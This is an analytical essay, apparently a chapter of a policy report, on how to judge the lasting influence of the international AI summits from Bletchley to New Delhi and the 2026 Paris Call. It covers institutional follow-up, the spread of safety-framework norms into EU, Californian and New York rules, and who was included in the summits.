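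This record will be hard for the AI summits to repeat, for two reasons. First, the nuclear summits could hand their work to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957 with its own inspectors, budget and members. No AI body has comparable powers. Second, some nuclear pledges stayed fulfilled without an institution to protect them because they were hard to reverse. Ukraine, for example, removed the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012, and bringing it back would have been difficult. A company can weaken its safety framework with a single website update, so AI pledges depend more on continued monitoring.

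### When permanence is a fault

An institution can last without being useful. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray examined international economic organisations and found that only about half were working properly, roughly 10% were dead, and nearly 40% were what she called zombies, which still existed but made little progress towards their goals. Zombies can survive because staff have jobs to protect and governments may find it easier to keep paying a small subscription than to argue about closing them. The risk of becoming a zombie is greater for AI institutions than for most others, because one designed around the models of 2023 could soon be studying the wrong thing.

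The objection applies more to unlimited mandates than to institutions themselves. A fixed term of several years with a review at the end gives a body time to recruit good people and gives governments a chance to close it. On the first of the five tests, evaluators should therefore rate a renewable term at least as highly as a permanent one. The International AI Safety Report has no such term, which protects it from a formal vote on its future but also means nobody has to decide whether it is still worth producing.

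The United Nations appointed the 40 members of its new scientific panel for three years, until February 2029, and asked the panel to report every year. The General Assembly resolution that created the panel in August 2025 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members. China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025.

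| Body | Basis | How far ahead it is settled | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Invitations from each host | 2028 | About 118 countries at New Delhi |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | February 2029 | 40 experts serving as individuals |
| UN Global Dialogue | Same resolution | May 2027 | All 193 UN members |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding agreement | Still being set up in July 2026 | 29 signatory countries |

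The Global Dialogue has formal authority, but it held its first session in July 2026 and its current mandate allows only one more. For now, the informal summits are planned further ahead. An evaluator should therefore check both an institution's legal basis and how long it is likely to last.

These new bodies could mean that the summits persuaded governments to take AI seriously, or that the summits left a need unmet. A rival could appear in either case, so the evidence has to come from how it started, who its members are and who runs it.

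The UN panel and dialogue grew out of an advisory group that the Secretary-General set up in the week before Bletchley. According to the United Nations, that group proposed both bodies in 2024, so the initial idea did not come from Bletchley. The summit more plausibly influenced the panel's work. Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. The panel's report and the Safety Report both argue that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may act too late, and both avoid recommending policies. But scientific panels often avoid recommendations, and Bengio's own views could explain the shared argument about waiting for evidence.

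The Global Dialogue looks more like a response to an unmet need. Most countries did not take part in the Bletchley summit. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the dialogue, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The summit series, which began with the dangers of frontier models, did not give many governments what they most wanted. The New Delhi summit came closer, but by then the UN had created the Global Dialogue.

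China's organisation is the hardest to interpret. Tanner and colleagues describe it as part of an attempt to build alternative institutions. Exclusion may have contributed to its founding, since China is outside the network of institutes, and the 2025 Oxford memo had warned that relying heavily on that network could discourage Chinese participation in the summits. But China also signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and a government that wanted to lead could have founded its own organisation regardless of how the summits treated it. Whom the organisation's 29 signatories send to future summits will be better evidence. If they keep sending ministers, the organisation probably supplements the summits. If they send junior officials or stay away, the summits will have lost part of the membership they gained at New Delhi.

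## Tracing a summit's influence on norms and agendas

A summit that leaves no institution behind can still have lasting effects by changing the agenda, meaning which subjects governments discuss, or norms, meaning what they think a government or company owes to others. One can change without the other. The observatory on AI's energy use that governments planned in Paris keeps that subject on the agenda, but it does not oblige any developer to use less energy. Norms can also grow stronger after a subject has slipped down the agenda. Safety was much less prominent at the Paris summit in February 2025, yet by the end of that year the EU, California and New York had all adopted texts under which leading developers are expected to have a safety framework.

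### How a norm spreads

The best-known account of how international norms spread, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), describes a life cycle with three stages. In the first, advocates called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that some behaviour is wrong or required. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, campaigned to protect wounded soldiers and medics after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a "cascade", begins. Other governments then adopt the norm to look legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

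Women's suffrage shows how much the spread of a norm can speed up. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some did so without any such pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. That figure is only a rough guide, because nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. It also matters whether the adopters include critical states, those whose absence would undermine the norm's purpose. France and Britain produced land mines, so their support mattered more to the campaign against them than that of a country that had none. Not every critical state has to agree, since the United States refused to support the land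 mine treaty and the norm spread anyway. Many norms never reach a tipping point. The campaign against alcohol failed, for example, although many of the same people ran the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage.

To find out whether a norm exists, Finnemore and Sikkink look at the reasons people give, and keep this separate from what they do. When the United States explained why it had to go on using land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, because otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. For AI, the evidence at each stage might look like this:

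| Stage | Evidence for an AI norm |
|---|---|
| Promotion by advocates | Named people propose it, a few developers adopt it, and the rest feel no need to explain themselves |
| Tipping point | About a third of states endorse or require it, including some that are home to leading developers |
| Wide adoption | Governments adopt it without a campaign at home, and developers that ignore it make excuses |
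| Taken for granted | New developers comply as a matter of course, and lawmakers no longer justify the rule |

### A procedure for tracing influence

1. Fix the wording or idea precisely.
2. Date its first appearance.
3. List the later texts that use it.
4. Look for contact between the texts, such as a citation, distinctive shared wording or people who worked on both.
5. Test rival explanations, including domestic politics, recent events and an older source that both texts drew on.

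If the only evidence is that a later text followed the summit, the evaluator should report only that order of events. A citation is better evidence because it proves that the drafters knew the summit's text, but they may have included it out of courtesy. If the same people helped draft both texts, they could have carried an idea from one to the other, though they may have held it before the summit.

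Being precise at the first step prevents false matches. Under the Seoul commitments, for example, companies should take account of "international standards" and "best practice", and California's law on advanced AI has similar phrases. Many other technology policies do too, so the overlap is almost no evidence that the summit influenced the law.

### The safety framework, from company policy to law

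The idea traced here is that developers should publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks and planned responses to those risks. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 after working on it with METR, which released a broader proposal later that month. Both came out before the Bletchley summit and eight months before the Seoul summit, so the idea did not originate at either one. The researcher Holden Karnofsky later argued that these "if-then" commitments let people prepare for catastrophic risks without first agreeing whether the danger was close. He also thought voluntary versions could serve as prototypes for regulation.

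Companies therefore influenced the summit before it could influence them. The Seoul text has the same structure of thresholds and planned responses, and Anthropic signed it. The summit added a deadline and a wider group of companies, including some from Asia and the Middle East. Of the later texts, the EU's has the clearest connection to the summits.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), asks signatories to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" with tiers of risk and the safeguards each tier requires. It also names the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments had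 planned at the Seoul summit, as a possible source of information about risks.

Bengio and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, were also among the 30 people who wrote the 2025 Oxford memo on the summit series. In that memo, Velasco and colleagues wrote that the Code had built on what earlier summits provided. Bengio and Anderljung were well placed to know this, though Velasco and colleagues were not neutral about the summits.

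However, the Code's recitals do not mention Seoul, and its commitment on frameworks cites only the AI Act as its legal basis. EU lawmakers had settled the text of the Act before the Seoul summit, so the drafters would have had to describe how developers should manage severe risks even without the summit. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) wrote in an earlier version, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that they drew on industry best practice and on international approaches, including standards from AI safety institutes. Industry practice could have supplied the framework without Seoul. The summits probably had some influence on the Code, but how much is unknown.

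The idea also changed between Seoul and the Code. At Seoul, companies promised to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code's commitment on frameworks requires them to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. It also adds a new requirement that companies estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. None of the law's sixteen opening findings mentions a summit. They credit a Californian working group, as well as the major developers, which had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as best practice.

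There is also a strong domestic explanation for SB 53. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Anthropic also wrote the first framework, so the idea could have passed from that framework into the law without any summit.

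Seoul may still have contributed indirectly to SB 53. Legislators could call frameworks an industry practice because a dozen companies had published one, and some of those companies had probably done so to meet the Seoul deadline. That finding would have been hard to write if only Anthropic and two or three others had frameworks. No document confirms this influence, so for now the evidence shows only that SB 53 came after Seoul.

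New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same text as California's SB 53, according to Zhang and colleagues. It differs in details such as the maximum penalty for repeat violations, which is $3 million rather than $1 million. The close wording is strong evidence that New York's text drew on California's. The RAISE Act is therefore not separate evidence of the Seoul summit's influence, and an evaluator who counted both laws would be counting the same uncertain link twice.

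In China, seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments" in December 2024. The name and date suggest that these were modelled on the commitments made at the Seoul summit. But the companies promised to assess and test their models, not to publish thresholds as the Seoul signatories did, and Chinese rules had already required security assessments for many public AI services since August 2023. National guidance on AI safety, issued in September 2024 and updated a year later, grades risks and now includes the loss of human control. Like the company commitments, the guidance isn't binding. Its resemblance to Seoul could be a coincidence, because it also fits China's long-standing emergency management system.

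The closest Chinese match is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research body, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise, as a template for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models should not cross. Two members of Concordia also helped write the Oxford memo on the summits, so they certainly knew the Seoul text. Influence is therefore plausible, but it may not have come through the summit, because they would also have known the Western companies' policies.

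| Text | Connection to Seoul | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies (from September 2023) | Came first and probably influenced Seoul | Voluntary |
| EU Code (July 2025) | Probable influence of unknown size | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties behind it are binding and have applied since August 2025 |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | Sequence, with a possible indirect effect | In force since 1 January 2026 |
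| RAISE Act (December 2025) | Sequence, since it follows SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Chinese company commitments and national guidance (2024–2025) | Sequence | Not binding |
| Shanghai framework (July 2025) | Plausible influence | Voluntary model |

The AI Act's duties applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcement.

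Zhang and colleagues write that company frameworks have "informed" the rules in the EU, California and New York, but they also describe jurisdictions as "independently reaching similar conclusions". Both can be partly true, because lawmakers may have borrowed the framework format from companies while worrying about the same dangers for their own reasons.

On this evidence, the norm has spread beyond its first advocates but has not reached a tipping point. The 27 members of the EU are about 14% of the world's states, well short of a third. Counting states is a crude measure here because few countries have a leading developer. California, where several are based, may matter more than most countries. The critical states are the United States, which has state laws but no federal law, and China, which does not require published frameworks.

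The reasons companies give for dropping a commitment are mixed evidence of a norm. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, citing collective action problems, meaning roughly that one company gains little safety by stopping alone. Such an excuse can suggest that a company recognises a norm, but Anthropic may have explained itself only to comply with SB 53, which since January had required large developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks. METR's policy director criticised the change, fearing that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually. This criticism was voluntary, but it came from an organisation that helped to invent the norm. Disapproval from a company's customers or from other governments would show that the norm had spread further.

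### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

The agenda changed more gradually than the summit titles suggest. It began to widen at Seoul, which Britain co-hosted six months after Bletchley. Seoul dropped "safety" from its title, and its leaders' declaration, as reproduced by the Australian government, builds on Bletchley but puts innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Paris went further by making safety part of one of five tracks, and New Delhi stressed development.

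Some observers think this diluted the original purpose. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk from the programme. Participants presented work on security threats and company safety frameworks in nearby hotels, and discussed the International AI Safety Report in a back room. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* points out that the final statement did not mention that report. It also quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who complained that the statement ignored a consensus about smarter-than-human AI that governments had reached at Bletchley.

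Others think the earlier agenda was too narrow and that widening it corrected this. The unions had objected to Bletchley's focus on speculative dangers, and many governments cared more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. The Paris statement called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), and about twice as many countries signed it as had signed at Bletchley. Even Velasco and colleagues, who wanted advanced AI to remain the core subject, accepted that a summit about safety alone could seem to dwell on the negatives. They defended this focus by arguing that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems, whereas subjects such as misinformation might not need a summit.

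The dilution reading fits Paris better. If the organisers had been correcting Bletchley's neglect of present harms, the summit should have discussed those harms more, but RUSI found discussion of them "notably muted" as well. New Delhi looks more like a correction, because companies there promised to test their systems better in neglected languages, which addressed a specific gap in the earlier pledges.

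### Influential and unsuccessful at once

If the Paris summit did weaken the expectation that developers must prepare for severe risks, it was influential, but anyone who wanted that norm to grow would consider it unsuccessful. Influence depends on how much a summit changed, while success depends on whether the change served the goal of the person judging it. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back, so he might have counted the same change as a success. Evaluators should therefore record the direction of a summit's influence as well as its strength.

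Critics who blame a summit for weakening a norm need to meet the same standard of proof as hosts who take credit for strengthening one. After the Paris summit, several large developers softened their promises to pause, but the timing doesn't show that the summit was the cause. Competition would explain the change at least as well, and Anthropic's reference to collective action problems supports that explanation. The new rules in Europe and California are also evidence against Paris having done great damage. The evidence that Paris moved safety down the summits' agenda is stronger than the evidence that it weakened the norm.

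### Does the Paris Call draw on the summits?

On 9 November 2026 President Macron, who had hosted the Paris summit, brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The meeting, which was not part of the summit series, produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Call came after all four summits, so an evaluator can check it for the influence of each.

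The Paris Call's list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and notes that the statement was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The texts also differ slightly, as only the Dutch version includes "verification" among the urgent priorities. Anyone tracing the Call's wording into later documents should note which version they used.

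The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the "Frontier Safety Commitments of the Seoul AI Summit" among five efforts that laid the groundwork. The others include a G7 meeting at Evian and a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, so by then governments were discussing AI safety in several places outside the summit series. The Call also gives a role to the network of AI safety institutes, using the network's new name. It does not mention the declarations from Bletchley, New Delhi or Macron's own 2025 summit.

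A comparison with AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments shows how much of their content the Call retains.

| Subject | Seoul, 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations | Report them publicly | Disclose them, along with known risks |
| Outside testing | Consider the results "as appropriate" | Support it "where appropriate" |
| Publication | A safety framework, by the next summit | Non-sensitive test results, with no deadline |
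| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Each company sets its own | None |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds | Build mechanisms that can shut a model down |
| Incidents | Work towards sharing information | Share warnings and agree on how to classify incidents |

The Call covers much of the same ground as the Seoul text and goes further on incidents, but it leaves out Seoul's most demanding part, which specified when a company must stop. The Call includes only a mechanism for shutting a model down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth.

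The main alternative explanation is that governments were reacting to recent events. Macron said that AI's rapid progress had already shown real risks to collective security, and governments alarmed by such risks might have written a similar text without the Seoul summit. Given the citation and the overlap in subjects, Seoul probably had some influence on how the drafters framed the Call. This evidence does not show that Seoul was the reason for the Call, or that the signatories now feel bound by what companies promised there. Five of the nine companies on the Dutch list had also signed the Seoul commitments. One of the five, Mistral, still had no published safety framework in June 2026, and endorsing a text that praised those commitments did not require it to write one.

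The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but neither of the two critical states, the United States and China, signed the Call. Google and Meta, which are among the largest developers, did not sign either. Britain wants to take international norms on AI to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so a leaders' declaration that repeated the Call's language on independent testing or incident reports would be better evidence that a norm is spreading than more signatures from governments that already agree.

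## Measuring who was included and what they could influence

In 2024 a UN advisory group examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The United Nations reported that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. According to the group's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (Digital Watch copy), the sample leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. The figure of 118 therefore overstates how many countries had no part in any AI agreement, but it is a useful baseline for a summit series that works by invitation.

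Eighty-nine countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Of the UN's 193 members, 75 belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives and 118 belonged to none. Even if all 75 had endorsed the declaration, 14 endorsers would have come from the 118. The real number is probably higher, because Nigeria and Türkiye signed at Bletchley but are not on the New Delhi list. The summit series has clearly reached new countries, but a list of signatures doesn't show whether those countries could change anything.

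### A ladder of inclusion

Velasco and colleagues distinguish countries that merely observe a summit from those that negotiate its text. An evaluator can divide this range into more steps and add what happens afterwards:

| Rung | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | The host's guest list for each session | A country may get into one session but not the one that matters |
| Attended | Delegation lists and speeches | A large crowd may contain few people who make policy |
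| Rank | The most senior person a government sent | Holidays, elections and bilateral quarrels also affect it |
| Signed | The official list | The text may ask nothing of those who sign |
| Helped draft | Working-group members and successive drafts | Participants may exaggerate their own part |
| Gained something | Money, tools, access or a clause the country wanted | The host may get most of it |
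| Took part in follow-up | Work in whatever the summit set up | Joining a body takes little effort |

Governments can skip a level of participation and still take part at a higher one. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement but joined the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which came out of the same summit and whose 91 partners included 11 governments and 37 technology companies. It therefore makes sense to record each level of participation separately rather than add them up into a score.

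Most evidence about drafting comes from the months before a summit. EU governments unanimously approved the Union's endorsement of the Paris statement four days before that summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) contains a draft from 10 February, six days before the summit began, that differs from the final text only in small corrections. The people who travelled to New Delhi therefore had almost no chance to influence the declaration there.

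Working group membership is a better measure of inclusion. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a group they chaired before the Paris summit. It met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. More than 100 countries attended the summit, so at least 70 were not in the group.

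### China, the United States and Britain

The table follows the official lists for each document. The New Delhi list is in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

| Document | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration, by leaders (2024) | Not invited to the session | Signed | Signed |
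| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement (2025) | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Attended, did not sign |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that the hosts reused the Bletchley guest list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so China's absence from the Seoul Declaration should not be read as a refusal. At Bletchley, too, China had signed the declaration but had no place in the leaders' session, where ten other governments and the EU discussed testing with the companies.

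China had a choice about joining the ministers' statement in Seoul. It took part in the meeting but stayed out of the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent. Its reason is unclear. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the Australian government's copy of the statement, so a missing name is weak evidence of disagreement.

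In New Delhi, China signed but was hardly visible. India had formally invited it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* (2025). But Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026) called China "all but absent", and a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described Chinese participation as almost nonexistent. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American AI policy institute IAPS, found the delegation smaller than in Paris, with fewer speeches and announcements, and suggested that Chinese New Year may be one reason.

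China sent a higher-ranking representative to the Paris summit than to Bletchley or New Delhi. A vice-premier went to Paris, while vice-ministers of science and technology went to the other two. Wu Zhaohui attended Bletchley, where The Star's *UK, US, China sign AI safety pledge at UK summit* (2023) shows him in the opening plenary, and Chen Jiachang attended New Delhi.

*I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026) reports that Liang Zheng, vice-dean of I-AIIG at China's Tsinghua University, also joined several rounds of consultations in one working group before the New Delhi summit and made detailed recommendations on its final documents. This is the institute's own account, and it is unclear how many of his recommendations were adopted. Still, judging China's part only by the size of its delegation would miss this work.

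The United States gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign in Paris, Reuters reported, although Vance had made clear in his speech there that he disliked heavy regulation. The British prime minister's spokesperson said Britain would sign only what served its national interest. Britain's objection to how the statement treated governance and security can't be the whole explanation, because Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is no clearer on governance and has one vague paragraph on security. Britain may have wanted to stay close to Washington on both occasions, or to please India on the second, and the signatures are consistent with either.

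The American change of position is easier to explain from the text. The New Delhi Declaration refers to "industry-led voluntary measures" and respect for national sovereignty, which suited a government that rejected global governance of AI. *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, also notes that the declaration leaves out "inclusivity" and that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" was renamed. The draft of 10 February already used the new name, Trusted AI Commons, so negotiators had made that change by then. The United States may well have asked for both changes, but confirming this would require earlier drafts that show who requested what.

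The United States also gained a chance to promote its technology, separately from the declaration. According to IAPS, its delegation offered American chips, models and infrastructure as a route to "AI sovereignty", and announced a Tech Corps to give other countries technical help. That offer may matter more to the US government than signing the declaration.

### What the global South gained

Research ICT Africa, an African policy research institute, reports in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* that 75% of New Delhi signatories were from the global South and 35% from the North. These figures add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. A count from the official lists puts the Southern share below 75%. Here "North" means Europe (including Russia but not Türkiye or Armenia), the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Israel.

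| | Bletchley | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed | 28 | 89 |
| Countries outside the North | 13 (46%) | 46 (52%) |
| African countries | 3 | 12 |
| EU member states | 6 | 27 |

The number of signatories from outside the North more than tripled, but their share barely rose because many more European countries also signed. Every EU member endorsed the New Delhi text, compared with 12 of Africa's 54 countries. South Africa and Nigeria did not endorse it.

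India set the New Delhi agenda, with seven themes that it called chakras, and other governments shared some of the work. Singapore chaired the science working group jointly with India and Canada, according to *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The group proposed a network of institutions that use AI in science, and the declaration takes note of it. This case links a government's place in the preparations to a named result. Few Southern governments have had such a role. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits India and the African Union with an active part in shaping the Paris summit, but finds that over 100 countries have no meaningful voice in AI governance.

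Southern governments did well at setting the agenda for the New Delhi summit. Its themes match what governments told the UN in its 2026 consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. The New Delhi Declaration covers three forms of capacity-building: affordable access to AI, training for workers and the sharing of successful uses.

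They got much less in commitments. The declaration mostly "takes note" of voluntary projects, and no government promises computing power or money in it. Research ICT Africa welcomes the broader support but calls the commitments minimal and "operationally thin". It points out that the declaration does little to resolve the shortages of infrastructure, computing power and capital that keep AI out of reach. It also regrets that New Delhi produced no new coalition of middle powers, whereas Paris had its coalition on sustainable AI. The institute was promoting its own programme on AI and justice, but anyone can check these criticisms against the declaration.

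India gained more than most other countries in the South. The investment pledges of over $200 billion were largely for infrastructure in India, and the declaration does not share any of that money with Mozambique or Bolivia, which also signed it. Even in India, people disagreed about who would benefit. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for a discussion of job losses, the power supply and the effect on artists.

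On this evidence, Kenya has advanced further than any other African country. It signed at Bletchley, joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, endorsed the New Delhi text and belongs to both the Paris coalition and the network of AI safety institutes, where it is the only African member. But Kenya was not in the smaller leaders' group at Bletchley or Seoul. Singapore was the only country in that group from outside the Global North.

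### Civil society

Attendance figures are especially misleading for campaigners, unions and academics. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Bletchley had room for about 100 people and that the organisers planned to divide the places roughly among ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, among the guests. The unions were right that many affected groups were left out, but those who attended shared a small venue with ministers.

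Hundreds of thousands of people came to the New Delhi summit, which was open to the public on its first days. In the news report *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), attendees said that it was accessible to far more people than earlier summits but had fewer senior policymakers. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), from the British foreign affairs think tank Chatham House, reported concerns that the summit sidelined civil society and said that some people would go to fringe events instead. Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective" for securing binding rights protections. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, was more positive. She had hoped that civil society would be included and does not say that it was, but she was pleasantly surprised by the attention to responsible AI.

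The UN consultations suggest that adding governments would shift a summit's focus towards capacity-building, while adding civil society would shift it towards safety. New Delhi included many more governments than Bletchley and gave less attention to severe risks. An evaluator who calls a summit "more inclusive" should therefore say whom it included.

### Does wider membership weaken an agreement?

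Many critics of the larger summits assume that including more countries makes agreements shallower, and there is a serious argument for this. In the late 1990s Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that governments can achieve deeper cooperation by starting with the few states that want it most and admitting others later. If everyone joins at the outset and the same rule applies to all, the least willing members keep the rule weak.

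In 2004 the political scientist Michael Gilligan replied that this trade-off depends on the assumption that all members must take on the same obligation. If members can take on different obligations, a reluctant country can join with a light one and the others don't have to reduce theirs.

Suppose five countries are willing to require 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1 safety tests for each new AI model. They join an agreement in that order, and each does exactly what the agreement requires.

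| Members | Same rule: tests per country | Same rule: total | Different obligations: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 28 |

Under a common rule, each new member lowers the requirement for everyone, but the total achieved still rises until the third country joins, so the smallest group does not achieve the most. When members have different obligations, every new member adds to the total. The Montreal Protocol took this approach by giving developing countries ten extra years to cut ozone-damaging chemicals, and every UN member eventually joined.

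Gilligan's reply has a weakness when applied to AI, because how much one country will accept may depend on what its rivals accept. A government might agree to ten tests if its main competitor does the same, but only two if the competitor agrees to one. Setting different obligations for different countries would then bring back the problem it was meant to solve, at least between the United States and China. It should work better for countries without leading developers, because a light obligation for Kenya gives no American company a reason to test less.

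Summit declarations appear to have weakened as more countries joined, which fits the pessimists' view, but wider participation may not be the cause. In the UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU "resolve" to do several things about frontier AI, and the text warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The 89 countries behind the New Delhi text mostly take note rather than resolve to act, and IAPS points out that the text never mentions frontier AI. The host, the agenda and the American government also changed between the two summits, and the United States would probably have insisted on voluntary wording in a meeting of ten countries too.

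Seoul allows a fairer comparison, since the two government texts came out a day apart at the same summit. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, which mostly expresses support and calls for action in general terms. Twenty-seven countries backed the ministers' statement, which was more specific. It addressed models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight, and it stated an ambition to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit. So the larger group produced the more demanding text. This may be because ministers usually deal with more detail than leaders, and China's absence may have made agreement easier.

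The evidence for a trade-off at AI summits is weak. The willingness of particular governments, above all the US government, seems to matter more than the number of countries taking part.

### Smaller meetings and two tracks

During the New Delhi summit, Chatham House argued that the event was too crowded, with too many agendas, to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It would prefer that smaller expert or regional gatherings develop and test solutions, which larger meetings could then spread. Its examples include panels of scientists, work on technical standards, and civil society's efforts to agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks. This resembles the sequence Downs and his co-authors recommended, except that experts, rather than the keenest governments, would often go first.

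However, small meetings do not remove the main obstacle. Chatham House itself says many efforts are a "non-starter" without Washington and Beijing, and neither government has to adopt what an expert meeting proposes. It also warns that smaller gatherings could reproduce the power imbalances of larger ones.

The Oxford proposal by Velasco and colleagues would keep a single summit but divide it into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part, perhaps as observers. In Track 2, a larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public. Countries would qualify for Track 1 by criteria such as their AI capabilities, expert talent and regulations, and whether leading developers fall under their jurisdiction. Members would review these criteria periodically.

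The memo's list of possible Track 1 members has 15 countries and the EU. It includes China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but no country from Africa or Latin America. It also leaves out Switzerland, the host of the next summit. Track 1 members would choose the hosts, and only they could bid to host. Brazil or Kenya could attend and perhaps gain something from Track 2, but would have no say over the main agenda. Velasco and colleagues defend the smaller group partly by arguing that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly.

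The plan could also vary countries' obligations more than it does. Track 2 countries would discuss the benefits of AI instead of taking on lighter safety duties. A summit that followed Gilligan's principle might ask countries with leading developers to test models before release and ask the others only to report serious incidents. Both groups could then sign the same safety agreement.

### The case for including most countries

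One objection to a small core group is that it lacks legitimacy, because AI also affects people in countries that have no part in developing it. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that a small club of rich countries would decide for everyone else. In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against leaving AI's future to a few countries or private interests. Governments may also feel less obliged to apply a rule they had no part in writing.

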